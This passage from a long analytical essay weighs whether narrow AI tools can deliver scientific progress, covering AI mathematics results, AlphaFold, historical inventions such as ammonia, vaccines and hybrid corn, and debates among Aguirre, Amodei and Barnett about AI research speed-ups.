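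There have also been failures. The British company BenevolentAI reported in 2023 that its eczema treatment had worked no better than a placebo. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of drugs from AI-based companies succeeded in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65 per cent. In phase 2, which tests whether the drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, no better than usual. Only ten drugs had completed phase 2, so that figure could easily change. The pattern would make sense if AI is better at designing safe molecules than at discovering which protein causes a disease.

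### From specialised provers to general models

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013, so precisely that a computer can check every step. When an AI system writes a proof in Lean, the computer can immediately check whether it is correct, whereas drug companies have no comparable way to test an answer.

DeepMind built two narrow systems for mathematics. In AlphaGeometry, one program lists everything that follows from the known facts about a figure, and when it gets stuck, a language model proposes an extra point or line. Too few human proofs existed to train the language model, so DeepMind generated 100 million examples from random figures. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general model, to translate about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof practised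 on them, learning from each proof that Lean verified.

In July 2024 the two systems attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual six-problem contest for the world's best school students. They solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The two they failed to solve were both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

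A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each entered a general model that worked in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit. Both solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard. DeepMind had trained its entry, a version of Gemini called Deep Think, further on solutions to mathematics problems and given it tips on Olympiad questions, so it was not purely general. Aristotle, a specialised system from the start-up Harmonic, also solved five problems, with proofs in Lean, though it was not under the same time limit. So by 2025 general models had caught up with specialised ones but not yet overtaken them.

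### The results of 2026

In the summer of 2026 an Anthropic employee told an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's general model, to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture states that all the important zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed, lie on one line. Claude didn't prove it, but made progress on a related problem. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, and that Claude, drawing on decades of earlier research, raised this to 67.2 per cent. Two mathematicians at Anthropic checked the paper and wrote a shorter version for experts.

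On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases and carries a million-dollar prize. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress with Levent Alpöge. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, recounts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were building on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Both projects relied on Lean. OpenAI's general model Astra also produced results in group theory, coding theory, lattice cryptography and several other fields, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

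In October OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem starts with a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three simple statements to hold, such as "x is true" or "y is false". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that all the conditions are met. With n variables there are 2^n possible choices, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Methods faster than trying every choice have existed for decades, but each still takes about 2^(cn) steps for some fixed positive number c. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could avoid this exponential growth.

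Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from less important factors, the number of steps is

2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

where K is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c above zero, and the hypothesis is false. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2^100 variables, far more than any computer could store. The best older algorithms have a c of about 0.39. Unless K is well below 1, the new algorithm is therefore slower than the old ones on every problem that anyone could actually run. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too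 many variables.

Finally, in November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), he describes the discovery as his own work with Claude. Three months earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not expect the techniques behind the 67.2 per cent result to lead to a proof.

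### What people contributed

Human involvement in these results varied widely. Alpöge, a professional mathematician, worked on the Riemann proof with Claude. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input". The model wrote 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words, in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The website hosting the paper labels the text as mainly AI-generated and the level of human understanding as "some parts".

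Even in that case, people had posed the problem, shown why it mattered and developed the mathematics the algorithm uses. Bosch's team at BASF, by comparison, had to work out what was destroying their steel tubes before they could look for a remedy. Hassabis considers asking the right question the hardest part of science. In the interview, published before the results of autumn 2026, he said AI did not yet have the creativity to do it. The autumn results answer famous questions that people had already asked, so they are weak evidence about whether AI can ask the right questions itself.

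Much work also remained afterwards. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its October manuscripts as a form of "raw research data", and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to study the refutation of their own hypothesis. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs.

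People also have to check that the computer has verified the right theorem. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that a translation into Lean may contain a mistake, in which case Lean verifies a proof of something else, though he thinks Lean has a good record so far. Tegmark's proposal for AI-built tools that come with proofs has the same difficulty, because someone would still have to specify what people want, and "drives safely" is much harder to define than a theorem about prime numbers.

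### Why a narrow system worked for proteins

Hassabis looks for three features when he decides whether AI can solve a scientific problem: an enormous number of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Predicting protein structures has all three, but predicting a new drug's effect on a patient does not, because only a limited number of drugs have gone through trials and measuring success takes years. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most of AI's recent discoveries have been in fields where checking is fast, such as mathematics, and that results in the life sciences cost more to verify.

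Mathematics also meets Hassabis's criteria. A prover can generate its own training data because Lean checks each attempt. This helps explain why AI advanced quickly in mathematics, but it doesn't explain why general models became prominent there, since AlphaProof and Aristotle also benefited from automatic checking.

The format of the answer is a better explanation. AlphaFold always receives a sequence and returns atomic positions, so its designers could shape the whole network around that task. A research proof can take almost any form. It may need a new definition or a method from another field, and most of what mathematicians know about such methods is in ordinary prose. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, for example, cites several works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system with no obvious connection to true-or-false conditions. A program built around the usual techniques for 3-SAT would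 have been unlikely to use octonions.

This is evidence for the value of breadth within mathematics, which is narrower than general ability. Claude can also write legal letters, but there is no reason to think that this helped it with octonions. A system that had learned all of mathematics and nothing else would be narrow AI, and it might have done as well. AI companies have also spent far more on general models than on specialised provers, so the general models may have done better partly because they had more computing power. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train two systems with equal resources, one on everything and the other only on mathematics.

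General models have begun to contribute to protein research too, but mostly by running narrow ones. Anthropic gave Claude up to $10,000 of computing per target to design small proteins that attach to a chosen molecule. Claude chose among specialised open-source models, ran them and combined their results rather than predicting the shapes itself. In *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Anthropic reports that a general-purpose research model then rewrote the code of more than 30 such models in just under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. The general model does work that a computational biologist would otherwise do, but it relies on the narrow models to predict protein shapes, a skill that neither it nor the biologist has.

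### More papers on fewer topics

AI might help individual scientists without helping science as a whole to the same degree. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify the studies that had used AI among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.8 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years earlier.

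Hao and colleagues also measured the range of subjects the research covered. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and found that AI research was spread 4.6 per cent less widely than other research. Papers that built on the same AI study also cited one another 22 per cent less, which suggests that scientists were working on the same popular topics without engaging much with each other's work. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data.

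The threefold difference in output is probably larger than AI's actual effect on a scientist's productivity, because ambitious people in large laboratories may be more productive and quicker to adopt AI. The narrowing is small and could also partly reflect which fields adopted AI first. Much of the AI in these papers was specialised software for analysing data, so the results are better evidence about narrow tools than about the general models of 2026.

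Their explanation fits Hassabis's criteria well. If scientists choose problems because there is enough data to train on, they will tend to neglect problems without it. Nobody could have built AlphaFold without the 150,000 structures, and most questions in biology have no comparable archive. AlphaFold is a partial exception to the narrowing because, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's analysis, its users worked on more unusual proteins than other structural biologists did.

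### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Terence Tao published it on his blog. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark. For mathematicians, they argue, solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

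The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss those ideas and simplify them until they reached the textbooks. If AI companies release proofs faster than anyone can absorb them, a solution no longer shows that anyone understands more than before. The medallists also complain that hurried papers fail to credit earlier work, and they worry about students, who learn to do research partly by working on problems that AI could now solve for them.

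The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two months later, was an extreme example. Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library confirmed that it was correct. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. (Alpöge had first said 250,000, which he later called a joke.) He suspects most of it is unnecessary.

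Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. For example, humans proved the classification of finite simple groups over several decades and thousands of pages, and no single mathematician can fully absorb the proof. He expects groups of mathematicians to study AI proofs in the same way. The comparison is fair with respect to length, but the people who classified the groups understood their own parts of the proof and could explain them to others.

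How much this matters depends on what people need from an answer. AlphaFold does not explain why a protein folds as it does, but a biologist who wants to block a pocket often doesn't need to know. In Mokyr's terms, a recipe is enough. A mathematician gains much less from knowing only that the Riemann hypothesis is true, since many had long assumed it and proved theorems that depend on it. The 3-SAT algorithm is too slow to use, so nearly all its value lies in what people can learn from it. O'Donnell and Kintali had simpler versions ready within days, whereas the Riemann proof still had no readable version a week after its release.

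## Whether narrow products imply narrow inventors

AlphaFold, an ammonia plant and a vaccine each have one function, but the people who made them needed to know about much more than that function. The main cases follow in order of date.

| Technology | What it does | Where people use it | Skills that went into it | Complementary inputs | Years from demonstration to large-scale effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
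| Watt's steam engine | Turns heat into motion | Mines, mills, transport | Physics of the vacuum, cylinder boring, boiler-making | Coal, stronger boilers | 80 to 100 |
| Smallpox vaccine | Protects against one disease | Medicine | Clinical observation, later freeze-drying and disease tracking | Heat-stable vaccine, forked needles, search teams | A few to wide use in Europe, 181 to the last natural outbreak |
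| Synthetic ammonia | Makes one compound | Farming, explosives | Physical chemistry, catalyst testing, metallurgy, mechanical engineering | Cheap hydrogen, compressors, crops that tolerate heavy doses | About 40 |
| Transistor | Lets a small signal control a larger current | Nearly every industry | Solid-state physics, metallurgy, circuit design | Pure crystals, the planar process, software | 24 to the microprocessor, almost 50 to faster US productivity growth |
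| Dwarf wheat | Turns heavy fertiliser into grain | Farming | Plant breeding, plant pathology, agronomy | Fertiliser, water, credit, local research | About 10 in India |
| mRNA COVID-19 vaccine | Protects against one disease | Medicine | RNA chemistry, lipid chemistry, structural biology, running trials | Trial volunteers, factories, cold storage, public money | About 1 |
| AlphaFold | Predicts protein shapes | Biology, drug discovery | Machine learning, structural biology | 150,000 known structures, computing power, laboratories | No large effect on health after 6 |

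The figures in the last column depend on the starting point chosen. The COVID-19 vaccine took over 15 years, rather than one, if we count from Karikó and Weissman's paper on modified RNA.

A few words are enough to describe what each technology does, but each drew on more than one field and needed things its inventors did not supply. The smallpox vaccine comes closest to an exception, because Jenner, a country doctor with no theory of immunity, showed by himself that it worked. But eradicating smallpox also took freeze-drying experts, a new needle and, in India and its neighbours, 150,000 field workers.

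The cases differ most in how widely people use the technology and how long it took to matter. The longest delays came where something else had to improve first. High-pressure steam, for example, was not worthwhile until boilers improved. The COVID-19 vaccine, by contrast, went into health systems that already had clinics and nurses, and governments had paid for doses in advance.

### From the product to the inventor

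The argument from history is that because the products were narrow, narrow ability is enough to invent them. The obvious objection is that people with general abilities invented them. They chose the problems. Haber returned to ammonia because of a quarrel with Nernst, and WHO's member states voted to eradicate smallpox when they could have picked another disease. They also worked out why things failed, as Bosch did with the burst tubes and Bardeen with Shockley's amplifier. And they organised adoption. Foege found missionaries with radios, and Indian officials bought 18,000 tons of seed and raised the price of wheat. History before AI therefore contains no example of a narrow system inventing and spreading a technology on its own.

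This objection defeats the inference, but it doesn't prove that inventors must be general. Until recently people did all mental work, and people have general abilities, so a general problem-solver was present at every step of every invention, whether or not the step required one. Similarly, the clerks who used to add up columns of figures could also cook, argue and raise children, but addition doesn't require those abilities.

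In both the ammonia and transistor cases, a narrow system could have searched a known set of options, such as Mittasch's catalyst samples, but the hard part was noticing that the answer lay outside the set.

Even that part took limited breadth, since chemistry and metallurgy were enough to explain why Bosch's tubes burst. An AI system trained on everything known about chemical plants and materials might have found the cause, and many people would still call it narrow. But somebody has to decide beforehand what the system should know. A sensible manager at BASF in 1910 would have included catalysis and the chemistry of gases but could easily have left out metallography, which chemical engineers hardly knew. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, which involves octonions, is a modern example of the same problem. The harder it is to foresee which knowledge a project will need, the wider the system's domain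 has to be, and at some point it is no longer fair to call the system narrow.

### "We have those"

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that narrow AI does not need to supply the general ability because human experts already do. Better nuclear physics does not require an AI that is a nuclear physicist, he writes, because "we have those!" To speed up medicine, he says, society should give biologists, chemists and medical researchers powerful tools, which they want and would use to enormous gain. He sees no need for a server farm with a million digital geniuses when there are already "millions of humans whose genius AI can help bring out".

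This is accurate as a description of the past. With better alloy tests, Bosch would still have been a person with general abilities using a narrow tool, as would Borlaug with a faster way to choose crosses. On this view, Aguirre needs to claim only that narrow systems can make inventors much more productive, not that they can invent. BASF's 24 test reactors are decent evidence for that.

His reply is weaker on quantity. There may be millions of experts, but their number grows slowly. Bloom and colleagues found that chip makers needed 18 times as much research effort to maintain the same rate of progress. If other fields are similar, the tools would have to keep getting better to hold that rate steady.

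Aguirre accepts that his approach would delay immortality and a cure for every disease, and he calls this "a real cost". But he argues that even the best medicines would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society, so people equipped with AI tools should try to solve the problem first.

He also argues that even if AGI had some enormous benefit that no tool could provide, it would still be better to wait. Almost everyone would still get the benefit if people waited until they could build AGI with a guarantee of safety, whereas everyone might lose everything if they rushed and it went wrong.

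The claim that almost everyone still benefits is true only if the wait is short, because people who die in the meantime get nothing. This is Matthew Barnett's main objection to delay. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he writes that a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved. That figure is too high. Around 60 million people die each year from all causes, or about 600 million in a decade, and even a very capable AI would not prevent all of those deaths from its first day.

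Barnett's method is more useful than his figure. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. With about 8 billion people alive, one percentage point corresponds to 80 million expected deaths. Under Aguirre's proposal, researchers with good tools would still save lives during the wait, so the deaths caused by waiting are only those that general AI would have prevented beyond that number. If, to use invented rates, general AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year and tools would prevent 12 million, a ten-year wait would lead to 80 million more deaths, which a one-point reduction in risk would just balance. Barnett counts only people now alive in his comparison, and he thinks delay would barely reduce the risk. We can use the history of fertiliser and vaccines to help estimate how many lives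 tools would save, but not to estimate the risk of extinction.

### A tool for biologists or a virtual biologist

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects the idea that AI is just a better instrument. He writes that many biologists doubt AI's value because they think of it as a way to analyse data. Analysis cannot produce more data or make bad data good, so they conclude that AI's role will always be limited. AlphaFold fits their description fairly well, since DeepMind could not have trained it without several decades of other people's experiments.

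Amodei answers that AI should be a "virtual biologist" that performs every task a biologist does. It would design experiments and run them, either by controlling laboratory robots or by directing people as a senior scientist directs graduate students. It would also invent new methods and ways of measuring. He repeats the point because he thinks people misunderstand it more often than any other. He finds AlphaFold encouraging, but only as a proof of principle from "a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

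Aguirre and Amodei both expect people and machines to work together, but they disagree about which of them directs the other. This affects what limits the speed of research. If tools instantly do half of a biologist's work, the biologist can finish at most twice as many projects, because the other half takes as long as before. A virtual biologist removes this limit because one can run more copies of it. Research is then limited by the time that cells take to grow and patients take to respond.

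Actual laboratories are somewhere in between. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that the two institutes use agents built on Claude to analyse data, annotate it and coordinate projects, tasks that can make a project take years. The system is general, but the work it does there is close to what Aguirre means by a tool. In chemistry, *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes ChemCrow, a language model connected to 18 chemistry tools. It has planned and carried out chemical syntheses, including that of a new chromophore, the part of a molecule that gives it colour. The 18 tools are narrow, and the language model decides which to use and in what order. Deciding this is a small part of the job for which, according to Aguirre, "we have those".

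Both plans also depend on how quickly scientists take up new methods. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) consulted eight senior biomedical researchers for *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, and all eight called the scientific community's uptake of new tools a critical bottleneck. The researchers also doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and execution of experiments. The sample is small, and senior researchers may underestimate a technology that would change their own jobs. But slow uptake is a particular problem for Aguirre, because biologists must learn to use a tool before it can help them.

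### Why 1925 could not have had MRI scanners

A reader of Barnett's essay proposed speeding up narrow systems like AlphaFold, which seemed to have produced most of AI's scientific advances, and slowing down large language models, which seemed to cause most of the problems. Mathematical results from 2026 have since weakened the claim about scientific advances. Barnett objected that medicine relies on a huge infrastructure for discovering, making and delivering treatments. More medical research in 1925, he argued, could not have made MRI scanners widespread without large-scale helium liquefaction. For the same reason, he doubts that better medical AI would be enough to cure cancer or reverse ageing.

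An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet to line up the nuclei of hydrogen atoms in the body. A radio pulse disturbs the nuclei, they give off a faint signal as they settle back, and a computer turns the signals into a picture. In most hospital scanners the magnet is a coil of superconducting wire, which must be extremely cold to carry a large current without resistance. Liquid helium, at about −269 °C, cools the wire. In 1925 only a handful of laboratories could make liquid helium.

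Other things were missing besides helium. Physicists did not observe magnetic resonance in nuclei until the late 1930s, and there were no electronic computers to construct the image. The example therefore contains both a gap in knowledge and a gap in industry. More research could have filled the first, though it would have been research in physics, not medicine. Filling the second required people to build and run plants.

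Separating the two gaps helps to show what the example counts against:

- **Narrow AI for medicine alone.** The objection succeeds. A perfect medical research tool in 1925 would have supplied neither the physics nor the helium.
- **General AI that only does research.** The objection partly succeeds. Such a system could have moved from medicine to physics and found the resonance sooner, but it would still have had to wait for the plants. Amodei's virtual biologist is exposed to this too if nobody uses AI outside the laboratory.
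- **Many narrow tools across many industries.** The objection mostly fails. Helium plants, superconducting wire and computers were themselves specialised products, and their makers were not trying to build a scanner. Tools that improved each of those industries would have brought the scanner closer.

Barnett could reply that somebody has to build each of these tools, while a general agent can move from one job to the next. That is a reasonable argument about cost, since von Wendt also concedes that many separate systems might be more expensive. But it is weaker than the claim that narrow tools cannot do the work.

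He adds that general agents are dangerous for the same reason that they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger without losing some of the usefulness. This may be true of the most capable agents, but reducing the danger need not reduce the usefulness by as much. For example, the ability to open a bank account would not help AlphaFold predict protein structures.

Barnett and Ege Erdil developed the economic side of the argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and, less directly, another 0.2 to public research, together roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from capital deepening, which means more equipment and buildings per worker. On these figures, if AI had doubled the contribution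 of research and changed nothing else, growth would have been 2.3 per cent a year.

This accounting probably understates the contribution of research. When a hospital buys its first MRI scanner, the statistics count the purchase as investment in equipment, but someone had to invent the scanner first. Companies that could only buy more of the old machines would eventually run out of good uses for them. National output is also a poor measure of health, because it includes the price of a cure but hardly any of the value of the extra years of life. Still, the figures fit the history of electric motors, which raised productivity only when factory owners built new factories around them.

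Erdil and Barnett also examined 14 tasks that a standard American survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that only six, such as writing articles and grant applications, require abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was in that group. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They conclude that by the time AI can do a scientist's whole job, it will already be able to do most other jobs. Some of their judgements look dated, since planning a study no longer seems beyond current models, but preparing tissue still requires physical work. If they are right, developers are unlikely to build an AI that replaces researchers and nobody else. More realistically, they would build either tools for researchers or machines that can replace workers generally.

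### Electricity and generalisation

In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) distinguishes two ways for a system to do well at many tasks, and this distinction fits the historical cases well. In the task-based approach, developers optimise the system for each task. Ngo compares this with electricity, which is powerful and has very general uses, but which engineers must design a specific way to apply to each job. In the generalisation-based approach, the system handles new tasks with little or no training on them, because it can reuse what it learned elsewhere.

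Ngo's example of generalisation was GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word of a text, but it achieved the best results of the time on several other language tasks without further training. His example of the task-based approach was the programs that played Go and StarCraft, which did well only at games they had practised heavily. He regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum.

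Humans are close to the generalising end of Ngo's spectrum. Evolution and childhood trained people on tasks unlike the ones they do for a living, and they manage because they can abstract what different situations have in common. Bosch could understand pearlite, for example, although understanding it had never helped his ancestors survive. In Ngo's terms, the great inventions were task-based, but generalisers made them. The argument from history goes wrong when it moves from the nature of the inventions to the nature of the inventors without stating that step.

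The value of the task-based approach depends partly on how often a task recurs. A tool that costs F to build and saves s per use pays for itself after F/s uses. DeepMind used AlphaFold on more than 200 million proteins, enough to justify almost any development cost. Bosch had to find out only once why his tubes had burst. A machine built to diagnose that exact failure would have been pointless, because its builder would have had to know the answer already. Research contains both kinds of work, and the rare, unrepeated problems can hold up all the rest.

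Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, is more optimistic about the task-based approach. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he argued that AI systems can take over the tasks involved in developing AI, so rapid improvement could happen without any single AGI agent. Specialised systems would build new specialised systems as needs arose. Ngo doubted that this would reach superhuman performance on complex tasks. Since then, general models have overtaken specialised ones in much of mathematics, but the general models that work on proteins still run specialised ones to predict shapes.

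Like Tegmark's proposal for AI-built tools, Drexler's scheme moves the general ability from the tools to whatever builds them. Aguirre also recommends that people combine AI components and ordinary software in ways they can monitor. He says no component would be close to AGI, but the whole system would be highly general, highly capable and strictly controllable. His case therefore rests more on controlling the whole system than on keeping it narrow. He wants people to make the key decisions. Where a system acts alone, he wants guaranteed limits on what it can do, with a stated probability of failure and a reason to trust that figure.

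It may be difficult to calculate how often a system that generalises will fail. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo attribute much of AI's growing usefulness to its ability to go beyond its training data, and they describe people as delegating work to such systems and supervising it. An engineer can calculate how often a valve will fail because the valve always does the same thing, but it is much harder to calculate how often a delegate will misjudge a situation that nobody has described yet.

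### Methods of inventing

In his study of American maize, the economist Zvi Griliches identified a category between a single product and a general inventor. To make hybrid maize, breeders first force plants to pollinate themselves for four or more generations, which produces uniform but weak inbred lines. When breeders cross two unrelated lines, the vigour returns, and some of the offspring yield more than ordinary maize.

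George Shull proposed this in 1908, but the seed was too expensive because it had to grow on one of the feeble inbred plants. Donald Jones solved the problem in Connecticut in 1918 with the double cross. The breeder crosses inbred line A with B and C with D, then crosses the two resulting hybrids. The seed for sale therefore grows on a vigorous hybrid plant, which produces plenty of it.

Breeders had to use the double cross again in each region to develop maize for the local climate and pests, which is why Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, called it "an invention of a method of inventing". Hybrids went from 6 per cent of Iowa's maize land in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940. Parts of Alabama did not reach 10 per cent until after 1948, and Griliches warned against blaming the farmers, since good hybrids for the South hardly existed before the mid-1940s.

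Griliches described the spread in each area with an S-shaped curve:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the percentage of maize land under hybrids in year t, K is the level at which it settles, b is the speed of adoption, and a sets the starting date. When b is 1, an area goes from 12 to 88 per cent of its final level in four years, and when b is 0.5 it takes eight. Separating these numbers made it possible to explain each one. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) reports that seed producers generally entered areas with a large market first, and that farmers switched faster where hybrids added more profit. Hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20 per cent almost everywhere, so the gain was worth more where harvests were already large.

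A method of inventing can lead to many products and still be narrow. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) notes that double-cross breeding is not very general because it works only for maize, and calls a method that is useful in many fields a "general method of invention". In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) suggested that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could be such a method. The distinction matters for long-run growth. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) point out that an ordinary innovation stops adding to productivity growth once everyone has it, while general-purpose technologies and new methods of inventing have long-lasting effects.

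This category provides the best historical support for narrow AI. A system that helped biologists invent tools could speed up a whole field without being able to do anything else. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that AI models of the cell would make it easier to invent widely useful tools such as CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. Such a model would be narrow by any ordinary standard, but nobody has one that works well enough yet, partly because the data to train it do not exist.

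Hybrid corn also shows how much work people still have to do after someone invents the method. Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, report that farmers in West Africa got hybrid corn 70 years after farmers in Iowa, and that farmers in Central Africa still had none. The method was in print the whole time, but each region needed its own breeding programme.

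Their model also shows what a faster search can and cannot achieve. Suppose each cross gives a variety with a random yield of at least θ, and that the yields above θ follow an exponential distribution with an average excess of m. The expected yield of the best of n varieties is then

θ + m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The sum in brackets grows very slowly. If θ is 2 tons per hectare and m is 0.2, the best of 100 varieties should yield about 3.0 tons and the best of 10,000 about 4.0, so a hundred times the work adds less than one ton. If breeders instead find new parent plants that raise θ by one ton, the best of 100 varieties should also yield about 4.0. Evenson and Kislev call such an improvement "recharge". In their data, the international institutes employed under 5 per cent of the scientists, yet 36 per cent of the modern varieties came from crosses made there. Another 20 per cent came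 from national crosses with a parent bred at one of the institutes.

A narrow AI that tests candidates a hundred times faster would speed up the search but would not by itself provide the recharge. Mittasch's decision to test mixtures as well as pure metals was a recharge, and it came from a chemist thinking about the problem. But plant breeders get much of their recharge from specialised programmes that collect old varieties from farmers, turn them into usable parents, or cross crops with wild relatives. Once somebody has set up such a programme, its staff need to know a lot about plants but very little else.

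## Whether AI could compress decades of progress

The compression claim is that AI will produce decades' worth of progress in a few years. The best-known version is Amodei's prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace* that biology and medicine will make as much progress in 5 to 10 years as human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. Those 5 to 10 years begin once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

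This forecast about general AI matters to the case for narrow AI because it suggests how much people would give up, or at least postpone, by building only specialised systems.

### Amodei's reasons

Amodei starts from how biology advances. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress. His examples include genome sequencing, CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He thinks biologists would make such discoveries at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, for these reasons:

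- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill and not luck or long experiments.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.
- Successful projects often began as small efforts that few people believed in, so a lack of money was not the main obstacle.
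- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

Some inventions could certainly have come earlier. The forked vaccination needle came more than a century after a book had recommended something similar. But Hall and Héroult both found a way to extract aluminium soon after generators improved, which suggests that other inventions come almost as soon as the last missing input is available. CRISPR is a mixed case. In 2005, biologists worked out that it was part of an immune system by matching its sequences to the genomes of viruses. Hardly any of those genomes were known in the 1980s, so even a cleverer biologist in 1985 would have lacked the data.

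Repeated success has another possible explanation. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets a bigger laboratory and better students, which makes a second discovery more likely.

Amodei lists five things that would limit even a very intelligent system. The historical cases contain an example of each:

| Limit | Amodei's example | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | COVID-19 trials had to wait for volunteers to fall ill |
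| Lack of data | Particle physicists have too little data to choose between theories | DeepMind needed 150,000 known structures to train AlphaFold |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | BioNTech had to test four vaccines in people to compare their side effects |
| Human constraints | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits | WHO's member states voted to eradicate smallpox but set aside no special funds |
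| Physical laws | A chip has room for only so many transistors | Hot ammonia breaks down again |

He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment several times, and each round takes time. He calls the tenfold figure a guess.

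### The century-in-a-decade model

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, try to calculate the speed-up for technology as a whole. They use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ is less than 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues' study of research productivity.

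In normal times research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The growth rate of technology stays constant if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which happens when technology grows by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. A century of progress in a decade means growing ten times as fast, at 12.5 per cent. The extra effort this requires has two parts:

1. To raise the pace tenfold at the start, S^0.75 must rise tenfold, so S must rise by 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5 times.
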